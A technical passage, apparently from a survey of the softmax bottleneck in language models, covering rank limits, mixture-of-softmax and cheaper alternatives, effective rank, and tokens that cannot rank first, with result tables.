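They then measured the rank for each model. They stacked the log-probabilities for every position in the Penn Treebank test text into a matrix and counted the singular values larger than the expected rounding error, since a matrix's rank equals its number of nonzero singular values. The rank was 400 for the softmax and 280 for MoC, equal to d in both cases, and 9,981 for MoS, almost the maximum of 10,000. Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021) repeated the measurement in *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models* and got 402 for the softmax, which is d + 2.

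The MoS model's predictions also varied more between contexts. The average KL divergence between its distributions for two randomly chosen contexts was 5.28 nats, compared with 4.86 for MoC and 4.76 for the softmax.

For the final version, Yang and colleagues varied the number of softmaxes and left the other settings alone:

| Number of softmaxes | Rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
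| 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
| 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

They took the fact that rank and quality rose together as strong support for their theory, and blamed overfitting for the slight decline in quality at 20 softmaxes. But rank and perplexity did not track each other closely. With three softmaxes the rank was already 16 times that of the ordinary softmax, yet perplexity was only 0.33 lower (58.62 against 58.95). Between 10 and 15 softmaxes the rank hardly changed, but perplexity fell by 0.36. Changing the number of softmaxes also changes the number of parameters, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rank from that of model size.

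Yang and colleagues ran a better test on a task in which the bottleneck cannot occur, predicting single characters in text that contained only letters and spaces. With 27 symbols and hidden states of several hundred numbers, d is far larger than V, so a single softmax can represent any distribution. If MoS helped for some general reason, such as its extra flexibility, we might expect it to help here too. But the softmax reached 1.49 bits per character, and four versions of MoS reached 1.49 or 1.50. This agrees with the rank explanation but doesn't exclude others. For example, a mixture may be more useful when there are thousands of plausible next words than when there are a few plausible letters.

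Examples from the Penn Treebank illustrate the gain. In a passage about Poland, the Soviet Union and political reform, the word to be predicted after "as the days go by the south" was "african". MoS gave "africa" and "african" a probability of 0.15 each, followed closely by the end of the sentence, and then by "korea" and "korean". MoC gave the end of the sentence 0.38 and had no country among its top five words. In an article on shop rents, the correct word after a dollar amount per square foot was "a". MoS gave high probability to "a" and the end of the sentence, while MoC favored "million" and "billion", as it might in any financial story.

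Yang and colleagues picked these cases from positions where MoS clearly outperformed MoC, so they cannot show how often this happened. The rank limit alone does not explain such errors either. An ordinary softmax can rank "african" first after "south" if the hidden state is right, and the proof does not rule out a network learning to produce that state.

The improvement required more computation, because the model has to score the whole vocabulary K times for every word. With equal batch sizes, training with 15 softmaxes took 1.9 times as long as with one on the Penn Treebank and 2.5 times as long on WikiText-2. On One Billion Word, training with seven softmaxes took 3.8 times as long. The mixture also used more memory. When a batch no longer fitted on one graphics processor, training on WikiText-2 took 6.4 times as long, which fell to 2.9 times when the work was spread over three processors.

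## 2018 to 2021: Cheaper fixes, and tests of whether rank was the cause

To avoid scoring the whole vocabulary many times, as MoS does, researchers looked for output layers that escape the rank limit with a single softmax. Kanai and colleagues, who had traced the limit to the logarithm undoing the exponential, replaced the exponential with another function g. Writing z_y = h·w_y for the logit of token y,

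P(y) = g(z_y) / Σ_v g(z_v)

The rank limit no longer applies if log g is curved. Kanai and colleagues also required g to be non-negative and increasing, so that the token with the highest logit stays the most likely, and they wanted gradients that stay finite when a probability is close to zero. Their choice, sigsoftmax, multiplies the exponential by the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)):

g(z) = exp(z) σ(z), so log g(z) = 2z − log(1 + exp(z))

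This curve has a slope of 2 for very negative logits and 1 for large positive ones, and it bends smoothly around zero. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore changes the probabilities, unlike in a softmax. If all the logits are large and positive, they lie where the slope is 1, and sigsoftmax behaves like a softmax. A model that can raise all its logits together can therefore approximate any softmax distribution arbitrarily closely.

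In the four-token model, a softmax always makes P(king) × P(woman) equal to P(queen) × P(man). With the same vectors and h = (1, 0.5), sigsoftmax gives king 0.62, queen and man 0.17 each, and woman 0.04. The two products are now 0.024 and 0.030, so they no longer have to be equal.

Sigsoftmax adds no parameters and almost no computation. Kanai and colleagues trained AWD-LSTM ten times with softmax and ten times with sigsoftmax. On the Penn Treebank, sigsoftmax raised the rank from 402 to 4,640 but lowered test perplexity only from 57.0 to 56.6, within the variation between runs. On WikiText-2, perplexity fell from 64.7 to 64.2. The Penn Treebank gain was larger under dynamic evaluation, from 50.5 to 49.2, and they suggested that a more expressive output layer adapts better to recent text. Mixing several sigsoftmaxes gave a lower perplexity than MoS, by 0.1 on the Penn Treebank and 0.3 on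 WikiText-2.

They also tried two simpler functions, and found that rank did not predict which function would work best. The ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, had a rank of 8,243 on the Penn Treebank but a perplexity above 1,000, because its gradients are unstable. The sigmoid alone had a rank of only 1,304 but a perplexity of 56.4, slightly lower than sigsoftmax's. On the larger WikiText-2, the sigmoid's perplexity was 68.2, much worse than the softmax's.

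### Learning the curve

Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, let the model learn the curve during training:

P(y) = exp(f(h·w_y)) / Σ_v exp(f(h·w_v))

Here f is an increasing function that is the same for every token and context. A plain softmax has f(z) = z, and sigsoftmax has f(z) = 2z − log(1 + exp(z)).

They proved that if applying some function to each logit separately gives the table a certain rank, then an increasing, continuous function can give it at least that rank. For example, suppose that each token has its own context in which its logit is a number found nowhere else in the table. A function that sends these V numbers to 1 and all others to 0 turns V rows of the table into an identity matrix, apart from their order, so the table has full rank. This function is not increasing, but by the theorem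 some increasing, continuous function also gives the table full rank.

The function in this argument would make a useless language model because it discards nearly all the information in the logits. Ganea and colleagues chose to learn f from data because they recognised that a full-rank table need not be close to the true one.

They also worked out how much a plain softmax loses in a single context when the unembedding vectors are fixed. If the true distribution is P*, the average loss is

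log Z(h) − h·m, where m = Σ_y P*(y) w_y

For a given h, the loss depends on the true distribution P* only through m, the average unembedding vector under P*. Ganea and colleagues proved that the best softmax is the highest-entropy distribution with that same average. Its KL divergence from P* is its entropy minus the entropy of P*.

The four-token model could not give king and woman a probability of 0.4 each and queen and man 0.1 each. The average vector under this distribution is (0.5, 0), and the most even distribution with that average gives every token 0.25. The model's best fit is therefore this even distribution, and the KL divergence of the true distribution from it is 0.19 nats.

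An increasing function can reduce this error but not remove it. The logits of king and woman always have the same sum as those of queen and man, so king and woman cannot both score above the other two, and an increasing function preserves the order of the scores. The closest it can get is a probability of 0.3 each for king, woman and queen and 0.1 for man, or the same with queen and man swapped. Either is still 0.12 nats off. A mixture of two softmaxes reproduced the distribution exactly. Both methods can raise the rank, but they differ in which distributions they can represent.

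For language models, Ganea and colleagues built f from 100,000 short straight pieces with positive slopes. To apply it, the model looks up the piece that a logit falls on, which is fast. They ran all the models themselves, except MoS on WikiText-2, for which they used the published result:

| Without fine-tuning | Penn Treebank perplexity | Seconds per epoch | WikiText-2 perplexity | Seconds per epoch |
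|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 58.37 | 60 | 65.22 | 120 |
| Learned function | 57.25 | 70 | 64.86 | 150 |
| MoS, 15 softmaxes | 56.43 | 150 | 63.33 | 550 |
| MoS with learned function | 56.02 | 220 | not run | not run |

The learned function achieved about half of MoS's gain on the Penn Treebank and a fifth of it on WikiText-2. Ganea and colleagues described MoS as several orders of magnitude more computationally demanding, but in their own measurements it took 2.5 to 4.6 times as long as the softmax.

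In a separate test, they removed the neural network and fitted vectors directly to 100,000 random distributions. The learned function usually beat both the softmax and MoS, most clearly when d was small and the vocabulary was large. Random distributions lack the regularities of language, so this test exaggerates how much a small d harms a language model.

### Mixtape

Two of the inventors of MoS took another route. Yang, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Mixtape*, mixed the logits before a single softmax, with weights that differ from token to token:

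z_y = Σ_k π_{k,y} (h_k·w_y), where π_{1,y} + … + π_{K,y} = 1

MoC also mixes before the softmax, but it uses the same mixing weights for all tokens, so the rank limit remains. Mixtape in effect scores each token against its own average of the K hidden states, so no single hidden state can replace them.

Computing these weights with a small softmax for every token would make the layer slower than MoS. Mixtape uses K = 4 and computes the weights from three sigmoid outputs, γ_1, γ_2 and γ_3, arranged as a tree:

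π_1 = γ_1 γ_2, π_2 = γ_1 (1 − γ_2), π_3 = (1 − γ_1) γ_3, π_4 = (1 − γ_1)(1 − γ_3)

The value γ_1 divides the total weight between two pairs, and γ_2 and γ_3 each divide one pair's share between its two members. The four weights always add to 1, so there is no need to sum exponentials and divide by the total.

Mixtape reduces computation further by giving all infrequent tokens one shared set of weights, because each has too few examples to learn good separate weights. Only the most frequent 10% of the vocabulary had separate weights in language modelling, and the most frequent half in translation. For the infrequent tokens, Mixtape is the same as MoC.

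Yang, Luong and colleagues gave each design the same 12 gigabytes of graphics memory. The table's last two columns compare the whole network's training time with the softmax network's. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and higher scores are better.

| | Softmax | MoS | Mixtape | Time, MoS | Time, Mixtape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 59.19 | 56.14 | 56.37 | 5.1× | 1.2× |
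| One Billion Word, perplexity | 42.77 | 37.10 | 36.52 | 8.5× | 1.6× |
| English to German, BLEU | 29.0 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 2.6× | 1.3× |
| English to French, BLEU | 43.0 | 42.1 | 43.9 | 5.9× | 1.2× |

The Mixtape layer on its own was 3.5 to 10.5 times as fast as the MoS layer. The whole Mixtape network was 20% to 34% slower than a softmax network when the vocabulary had 10,000 to 32,000 tokens, and about 60% slower when it had 100,000. The MoS translation scores came from another group's paper, so they are only roughly comparable with Mixtape's.

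Sharing the weights also limits the rank. On the Penn Treebank, 1,000 words had their own weights, while the logits of the other 9,000 lay in a space of about d dimensions. The rank therefore could not be much higher than 1,000 + d, whereas MoS had reached 9,981. Perplexity was 56.37 with sharing and 56.33 without it, so any rank lost to sharing had almost no effect on perplexity.

### Models with a high rank and no gain

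By 2019 several designs had broken the rank limit and lowered perplexity, which suggested that the limit had been holding models back. Parthiban and colleagues retrained the main designs on the Penn Treebank, using the same rule for every model to decide when to switch optimizers late in training. The rule also improved the softmax baseline, and the other designs' gains over it were smaller than published. Sigsoftmax went from 0.40 perplexity points better than the softmax to 0.06 worse, and the lead of the learned functions fell from 1.11 points to 0.43.

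They then generalised sigsoftmax to a family of curves with two settings, c and k:

log g(z) = k(z − c) + c − (k − 1) log(1 + exp(z − c))

The slope is k for inputs far below c and 1 for inputs far above it. Setting k = 1 gives the softmax, and setting k = 2 and c = 0 gives sigsoftmax. Parthiban and colleagues fixed c and k before training and tried 72 combinations on the Penn Treebank and 36 on WikiText-2. The resulting models had a wide range of ranks but the same number of parameters.

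The correlation between rank and perplexity had a magnitude of about 0.5 on both corpora. Keeping only models within a band of one perplexity point, to exclude outliers, reduced it to 0.24 and 0.21. Part of that drop is an artefact, because narrowing the range of one variable usually weakens a correlation.

The averages over eleven runs per design are stronger evidence. For the generalised sigsoftmax, they chose settings that had given both a high rank and a low perplexity, which if anything favoured the rank explanation:

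| | Rank, Penn Treebank | Perplexity | Rank, WikiText-2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 402 | 57.08 | 402 | 64.63 |
| Sigsoftmax | 5,113 | 57.05 | 6,634 | 64.35 |
| Generalised sigsoftmax | 8,904 | 57.00 | 10,122 | 64.50 |
| Learned function | 496 | 56.80 | 524 | 64.16 |
| MoS | 9,981 | 54.91 | 15,734 | 61.96 |

On the Penn Treebank, raising the rank to 22 times that of the softmax improved perplexity by 0.08, which was not statistically significant. The learned functions did better with a rank barely above the softmax's limit.

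Parthiban and colleagues found that training the slopes of f contributed nothing measurable to the gain from the learned functions. When they gave f random slopes and never trained them, perplexity on the Penn Treebank was 56.82, against 56.81 with learned slopes. The models with frozen slopes fitted the training text worse than the softmax did but the test text slightly better, which is typical of regularisation.

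They also rechecked the passages Yang and colleagues had used to show that MoS predicted the right word where MoC did not, and added six they chose themselves and six chosen at random. In all three groups, whenever a high-rank model had the true word in its top five predictions, at least one low-rank model did too.

### The lead of MoS

Only MoS had both a high rank and a clear lead. Parthiban and colleagues replicated the finding that adding softmaxes raises the rank and lowers perplexity. They then kept the number of softmaxes at 15 on WikiText-2 and reduced the dropout in the MoS layer, which raised the rank but made perplexity worse.

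They also pointed out that MoS and the softmax baseline had different settings. The last recurrent layer's output had 620 dimensions in the MoS model and 400 in the baseline, and the batch sizes were 12 and 20. For a fairer comparison, they set the batch size to 12 and both the recurrent output and d to 280 in both models, which gave MoS 17.5 million parameters and the softmax model 16.4 million. The softmax model still did worse after some tuning, so they widened it to 340, for a total of 17.6 million parameters, and tuned the regularisation of both models. MoS then reached a perplexity of 56.39 and the softmax model 56.45 (p = 0.62). The spread between runs was small enough to rule out a lead of more than about 0.2.

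This result shows that a somewhat wider softmax can match a mixture of the same size on the Penn Treebank. It does not show that the rank limit was harmless, because widening d from 280 to 340 also raises the limit. Matching the settings also raised the perplexity of MoS from 54.91 to 56.39. The mixture computes all 15 of its hidden states from the recurrent output, so cutting that output from 620 numbers to 280 may have hurt it more than it would hurt a softmax.

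The gains of MoS and Mixtape on One Billion Word, where overfitting was unlikely, are harder to explain by regularisation. A master's thesis from the same university, *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Word-Level Recurrent Language Models*, went further than the paper and concluded that no model had yet gained expressiveness just from breaking the bottleneck. That conclusion is too strong without a test on a large corpus.

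The experiments establish that high rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower perplexity. Later work takes this into account. For example, *onóna* (2026) proves that its mixture can exceed the rank limit, but warns that the proof does not show that rank explains the measured gains.

### Why the numerical rank overstates

The numerical rank is the number of singular values larger than the expected rounding error. Each singular value measures how much of the table lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. A direction that contributes one part in a million adds as much to the rank as the largest one. Applying a slightly nonlinear function to the logits is enough to create thousands of tiny singular values.

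Parthiban and colleagues proposed an effective rank instead. For a small number ε, it is the smallest k for which the k largest singular values satisfy

σ_1² + … + σ_k² ≥ (1 − ε)(σ_1² + … + σ_n²)

where σ_1 to σ_n are all the singular values in decreasing order. In words, it is the number of directions needed to account for a share 1 − ε of the table's total sum of squares. On the Penn Treebank they found:

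| | Numerical rank | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 402 | 52 | 201 | 306 |
| Sigsoftmax | 4,979 | 100 | 297 | 1,038 |
| Generalised sigsoftmax | 8,989 | 100 | 559 | 3,456 |
| Learned function | 580 | 50 | 198 | 335 |
| MoS | 9,983 | 81 | 1,521 | 6,428 |

MoS needs 81 directions to account for 99.9% of the sum of squares, and the softmax needs 52, although the numerical rank of MoS is 25 times that of the softmax. Nearly all the extra rank comes from directions that together contribute less than 0.1% of the sum of squares.

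The effective rank can also mislead in the other direction. In logarithms, an error that turns 0.000001 into 0.0000001 is as large as one that turns 0.5 into 0.05. Most tokens are very unlikely in any given context, so their large negative log-probabilities dominate the sum of squares, although they hardly affect the perplexity. Ganea and colleagues had already objected to squared error on log-probabilities for this reason. The last thousandth of the sum could still contain differences between likely words, so a low effective rank doesn't prove that a narrow output layer is good enough.

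### A test in one transformer codebase

All the perplexity tests above used recurrent networks, which transformers were replacing. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) reimplemented dozens of proposed transformer changes, including a mixture of 15 softmaxes, in a single Google codebase. Their baseline had 223 million parameters, d = 768 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They trained every variant on web text with the same settings, then fine-tuned it on three tasks. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German.

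| | Softmax | MoS |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 223 million | 232 million |
| Operations (trillions) | 11.1 | 16.3 |
| Training steps per second | 3.50 | 2.24 |
| Final loss on held-out web text (nats) | 1.838 | 1.821 |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 71.66 | 76.77 |
| XSum (summarisation) | 17.78 | 17.62 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 23.02 | 22.75 |
| English to German, BLEU | 26.62 | 26.82 |

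The 0.017-nat difference in loss means the model gave the correct token about 1.7% more probability on average. The gain on One Billion Word had been 15%. Training was 36% slower.

The SuperGLUE score was the highest of any variant in the main comparison, but the baseline's score was probably low by chance. Replacing the baseline's activation function with a similar one, GeLU, left the final loss unchanged at 1.838 but raised the SuperGLUE score to 75.79. Other changes improved the model more and slowed it less. For example, SwiGLU, a gated version of the layers between the attention steps, lowered the loss to 1.789 without slowing the model.

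A second comparison used a different way of encoding word positions. MoS again had a lower final loss than the baseline, 1.843 against 1.865, but ran more slowly, at 2.50 steps per second against 3.90. It was also less stable. Over five short runs its average loss was 3.11 with a standard deviation of 1.17, while the baseline varied by 0.005.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) updated the study in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, using models of 1.2 and 3 billion parameters. They tested 19 changes to attention, feedforward layers, normalisation and the connections between layers. Several replace the softmax inside attention, but none alters the output layer, so the update leaves open whether a mixture of softmaxes would help a larger model.

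### Why the plain softmax stayed

Izzo notes that the plain softmax is still the most popular choice in modern transformers. The replacements that added little compute gained too little to matter, and the mixture of softmaxes, which gained most, needed much more compute. That requirement has also grown with the vocabulary. In Qwen3.5-4B, each softmax multiplies the hidden state by 636 million weights, so a mixture of 15 would need about 9.5 billion multiplications per token in the output layer alone, more than twice the model's nominal four billion weights.

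Developers could also ease the rank limit by widening the hidden state instead of changing the output layer. With far more training text than the small corpora of 2017 provided, models can use hidden states of several thousand numbers, and the extra width improves every layer, including the last.

The softmax also makes it easy to find the most likely token during text generation, because the software only has to compare logits and can skip the exponentials and the sum. The same is true if an increasing function is first applied to every logit. With MoS, the software has to normalise all K distributions and average them to find the most likely token.

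Gemma 4 is a partial exception. It caps each logit with an increasing, nonlinear function of the kind Ganea and colleagues studied, so the rank bound of d + 1 does not strictly hold.

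## 2020 to 2022: Tokens that can never rank first, and pairs that cannot lead together

The rank limit applies to whole tables of log-probabilities, and the perplexity tests did not show which predictions, if any, it makes worse. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups studied the arrangement of the unembedding vectors to find out whether some tokens can never be the most likely, or some pairs of tokens never the two most likely, whatever the hidden state.

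### Tokens inside the convex hull

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, started with single tokens. Their argument uses the convex hull of a set of points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A point lies in the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the points in the set, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

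Suppose the unembedding vector of token p is such an average of the other tokens' vectors, w_p = Σ_i a_i w_i. Taking the inner product with h gives

h·w_p = Σ_i a_i (h·w_i)

The logit of p is a weighted average of the other logits, with the same weights in every context. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so some other token always has a logit at least as high.

The vectors of king, queen, man and woman in the four-token model are the corners of a rectangle. A fifth token, person, at (0.5, 0) lies at the centre, so its logit is always the mean of the other four. With h = (1, 0.5), the four logits are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the logit of person is 0.5. The logit of person equals the highest logit only at h = (0, 0), where all five tokens tie.

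The argument also caps the token's probability. The exponential curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. Dividing by Z(h) gives

P(p) ≤ Σ_i a_i P(i)

The probability of person is therefore at most a quarter of the combined probability of the other four tokens, so it can't exceed 0.2. The cap varies with the position of the vector, but no token in the hull can exceed 0.5, because another token is always at least as likely. A mixture of softmaxes that share one unembedding matrix doesn't remove the cap, because the inequality holds in each softmax and averaging preserves it.

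If w_p lies outside the hull of the other vectors, some plane separates it from them. A hidden state perpendicular to that plane, pointing to the side of p, gives p the highest logit, and lengthening the hidden state brings p's probability as close to 1 as desired. So without biases, a token can rank first alone exactly when its vector is outside the hull of the others.

Demeter and colleagues stressed that the effect comes from how the vectors are arranged, not from the number of dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to avoid it, since vectors spread around a circle all lie on the edge of the hull. Rare words are the most likely to be affected, because they tend to have short vectors, which lie near the middle. In their example, if the vector of "America" were inside the hull, the model could not give the word a high probability after "the United States of", however predictable it is.

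### How often it happened in small models

The standard exact software for testing whether a vector is inside a hull was too slow above ten dimensions, so Demeter and colleagues used an approximation. Token p can rank first if some direction h satisfies h·(w_i − w_p) < 0 for every other token i, so each difference vector w_i − w_p rules out all directions within 90 degrees of it. They ruled out only directions within a smaller angle, 70 to 83 degrees, and classified a token as inside the hull if no direction remained. On the first ten dimensions of one model, where an exact answer was available, the method found 68% of the interior tokens and almost never labeled other tokens as interior.

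They trained AWD-LSTM and a mixture of softmaxes on WikiText-2 with small hidden sizes. For each word, they took the highest probability the model gave it anywhere in the training text, then averaged these separately for the 500 highest-scoring words inside the hull and the 500 highest-scoring outside it. The last column gives the figure for a trigram model, which counts three-word sequences and has no vectors.

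| Model | d | Words inside | Probability, inside | Probability, outside | Trigram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 44.3% | 20.7% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 89.2% | 15.6% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 99.0% | 12.5% |
| MoS | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 76.5% | 16.8% |
| MoS | 100 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 92.9% | 22.6% |
| MoS | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 97.3% | 30.9% |

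The gap between the two groups is large, and short vectors explain only part of it. Among words with vectors of similar length in the mixture with d = 100, those inside the hull averaged 1.4% and those outside averaged 4.1%. The counts are less reliable, because they depend partly on Demeter and colleagues' choice of the narrowest band that put at least 1,000 words inside, and because a check in ten dimensions is weak evidence about 200. The 40% in the last row is also close to the 50% ceiling for interior words, so the method had probably misplaced some of them.

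To estimate the effect on perplexity, they averaged the mixture with d = 100 and the trigram model, weighted 0.8 and 0.2, in contexts that had preceded an interior word in the training text. Test perplexity on the interior words fell from 645.6 to 306.7, but over the whole text it fell only from 67.4 to 67.0. Word counts may help with rare words in general, and the experiment did not compare the interior words with equally rare words outside the hull.

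### An exact test on 150 models

The effect had weakened as d grew, which left open whether it occurs in models that people use. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, built a test that gives a definite answer. They call a token unargmaxable if no hidden state gives it the highest logit. For token t the question is whether some h satisfies, for every other token i,

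h·(w_i − w_t) + (b_i − b_t) < 0

where the b's are the biases, which the earlier theorem had left out. Each inequality confines h to one side of a plane. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can decide whether any point satisfies them all. Grivas and colleagues had it look for the largest ball that fits into the region, with every entry of h between −100 and 100. If a ball fits, its centre is a hidden state for which t wins. If none fits, t is unargmaxable within those limits.

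The limits matter because of the biases. If the token "person" has a bias of 1 and the other four tokens have none, "person" ranks first at h = (0, 0) with a probability of 0.40. But it ranks first only inside a small diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1). In other cases, such a region could lie so far from the origin that no real hidden state reaches it.

Running this linear program for every token would have taken too long, so a fast search came first. It starts with h = w_t. If another token scores highest, the search reflects h across the plane on which that token and t tie, and tries again, up to 2,500 times. Only tokens for which the search finds no h that ranks them first go to the linear program. For the original person token, without a bias, the search would keep reflecting h until it reached the limit, and the linear program would then prove that no solution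 exists.

Grivas and colleagues checked seven language models and 143 translation models:

| Models | Number checked | d | With unargmaxable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa and GPT-2 | 7 | 768–1,024 | 0 |
| Helsinki, translation | 32 | 512 | 13 |
| FAIR (Facebook), translation | 4 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Edinburgh, translation | 82 | 500–512 | 0 |
| Bergamot (translation in the browser) | 25 | 256–1,024 | 0 |

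The 13 Helsinki models had between 1 and 184 such tokens each, with the most in the Arabic-to-English and Russian-to-English models. Of more than 400 distinct tokens, 307 were single characters, and most of the others were noise, such as strings of repeated accented letters. Only two were word stems: "erecti", which came from misspellings and rare clinical terms, and a capitalised form of the Russian for "preliminary". Grivas and colleagues expected no visible effect on quality because translation models can usually spell the same word with other tokens. They checked only the target language's tokens, excluding digits and punctuation, and considered only greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Translation systems usually use beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences.

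A small d did not predict unargmaxable tokens. Bergamot's compact models with d = 256 were easier to verify as free of them than the d = 1,024 models they were distilled from. Three Edinburgh models for Chinese to English, which differed only in their random starting weights, had 8, 3 and 366 tokens that needed the exact test. With 10,000 tokens and randomly drawn vectors, unargmaxable tokens should disappear once d exceeds about 30. Those in real models therefore result from how training arranges the vectors, and most are rare tokens.

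Later checks gave similar results. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used the same code on two transformer language models and found no unargmaxable word. Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, found none in Llama-3.2-1B or Llama-3.1-70B at full precision. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 1,400 barely trained rows were so close together that the method could not separate them reliably.

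Rounding the output layer to 8 bits left more tokens unable to rank first, because rows that had differed slightly became identical, and tokens with identical rows always tie. One common rounding scheme did this to 264 tokens in Llama-3.2-1B, 235 of them reserved special tokens, and to 834 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 550 of them Thai. None of these was the correct next token at any of 32 million positions in Wikipedia text. Much coarser rounding did cause harm. At 3 bits, 175 GPT-2 tokens, including the single digits, could no longer rank first, and in 400 documents Pappalardo counted 52 places where the original model had correctly predicted a digit that the rounded model could not rank first.

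### Pairs that cannot lead together

A token that can rank first may still be unable to share the top two ranks with some other token. In *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, Chang and McCallum (2022) gave GPT-2 a sentence about a jester deciding whether to bow first to the woman or the king. The next word should be "woman" or "king", but GPT-2 could rank "queen" second.

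Chang and McCallum attributed the problem to the parallelogram that also appears in the four-token model. Its unembedding vectors satisfy king + woman = queen + man, so the logits of the two pairs always have the same sum, and king and woman cannot both outrank queen and man. In any parallelogram of unembedding vectors, the tokens at two opposite corners cannot both outrank the other two.

The parallelogram reduces the number of rankings the model can produce. Four tokens have 24 possible rankings, and Grivas and colleagues note that a model with d = 2 and no biases can produce 12 of them if its vectors have no special pattern. The four-token model produces only 8, and none of these puts king and woman, or queen and man, in the top two places. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) treats the set of rankings that an unembedding matrix allows as a way to identify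 the model.

Chang and McCallum proved a more general theorem about any set of linearly dependent unembedding vectors. If the vectors lie on one side of a plane through the origin, some subset of their tokens cannot have positive logits that are all higher than the rest. The condition that the logits be positive is awkward, since adding the same vector to every unembedding vector can change the signs of the logits but changes no probability. Chang and McCallum drop the condition on their poster, which is valid for the parallelogram, because each side of its equation adds two vectors with weight 1, but not in general. In their example, the vector for "UMass" equals 0.2 times the vector for "University" plus 0.2 times the vector for "Massachusetts". If the logits of "University" and "Massachusetts" are both −5, the logit of "UMass" is −2, so "UMass" ranks first.

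A version without the condition follows from Radon's theorem, a 1921 result in geometry. Any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. Some weighted average of the logits in one group then equals a weighted average of those in the other, so the logits in one group can't all be higher than those in the other. Two such splits are king and woman against queen and man, and person against the other four tokens. Every model with V much larger than d has many of these splits. But when d is in the thousands, each group may contain hundreds of tokens, and no text requires such a group to lead. Analogies matter because they could produce splits with only two tokens on each side.

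In trained models the analogies hold only approximately. Write ε for king + woman − queen − man, computed on the unembedding vectors. Then

log [P(king) P(woman) / (P(queen) P(man))] = h·ε

and the right-hand side is at most the length of h times the length of ε. Chang and McCallum use a length of 20 for h and 0.01 for ε as an illustration, which limits the left-hand side to 0.2. Probabilities of 0.4 for king and woman and 0.1 for queen and man need log 16, or 2.77. With ε of length 0.14 or more, a hidden state of length 20 could reach that value.

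It therefore matters how close real vectors come to satisfying an exact equation. Chang and McCallum compared sets of related words with random sets and found that the related ones were closer to linear dependence. Larger models were not consistently further from it. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was further from dependence than the smallest GPT-2 for analogies but closer for sets of similar words. These measurements show that it can be harder for such a pair to lead together, but not that it is impossible in these models.

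### The closest distribution the model can reach

When the target is out of reach, training pushes the model towards the nearest distribution that it can produce. Ganea and colleagues had proved that this distribution has the same average unembedding vector, m, as the true one. The slope of the loss, log Z(h) − h·m, explains why. Differentiating log Z(h) gives the average unembedding vector under the model's own probabilities, so the slope is

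Σ_y P(y) w_y − m

The loss is convex in h, so any hidden state where its slope is zero minimizes it. At such a state, the model's average vector equals the true average vector.

For the target of 0.4 each for king and woman and 0.1 each for queen and man, the slope is zero at h = (0, 0). This confirms that the four-token model can get no closer to the target than the uniform distribution, which is 0.19 nats away.

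Favouring one of the two correct words is much worse. With h = (2.06, 1.03), king gets 0.79 but woman only 0.01, and the divergence is 1.1 nats. The best this output layer can do is spread probability over the two wrong words as well.

### Several hidden states for one prediction

A mixture of softmaxes solves the problem by putting one hidden state near "king" and another near "woman". Chang and McCallum saw two weaknesses in it. The mixture computes all its hidden states from a single one, so they cannot move independently. It also scores the whole vocabulary once per softmax, so each additional hidden state adds a lot of computation.

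Their alternative, multi-facet softmax, averages three softmaxes and computes their hidden states from nine vectors, those at the last three positions in each of the last three layers. The first softmax also divides the vocabulary into four parts by position in the token list and uses a different hidden state for each part, so it still computes only one inner product per token.

The four-token model shows why the division can help. If one part contains king and woman and uses the hidden state (2.77, −1.39), and another contains queen and man and uses (0, 0), the logits for king, woman, queen and man are 1.39, 1.39, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 4, 4, 1 and 1, so a single softmax gives exactly 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

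Chang and McCallum attached the various output layers to the released GPT-2 models and continued training on web text and Wikipedia. The table lists test perplexity and the time to process a batch.

| | Small, web | Small, Wikipedia | Time (ms) | Medium, web | Medium, Wikipedia | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.72 | 24.06 | 84 | 15.89 | 20.34 | 212 |
| Softmax, nine input vectors | 18.50 | 23.89 | 87 | 15.76 | 20.29 | 219 |
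| Softmax, four vocabulary parts | 18.77 | 24.08 | 88 | 15.89 | 20.30 | 218 |
| MoS, three softmaxes | 18.63 | 23.81 | 130 | 15.79 | 20.11 | 270 |
| Multi-facet softmax | 18.29 | 23.45 | 138 | 15.64 | 20.02 | 283 |

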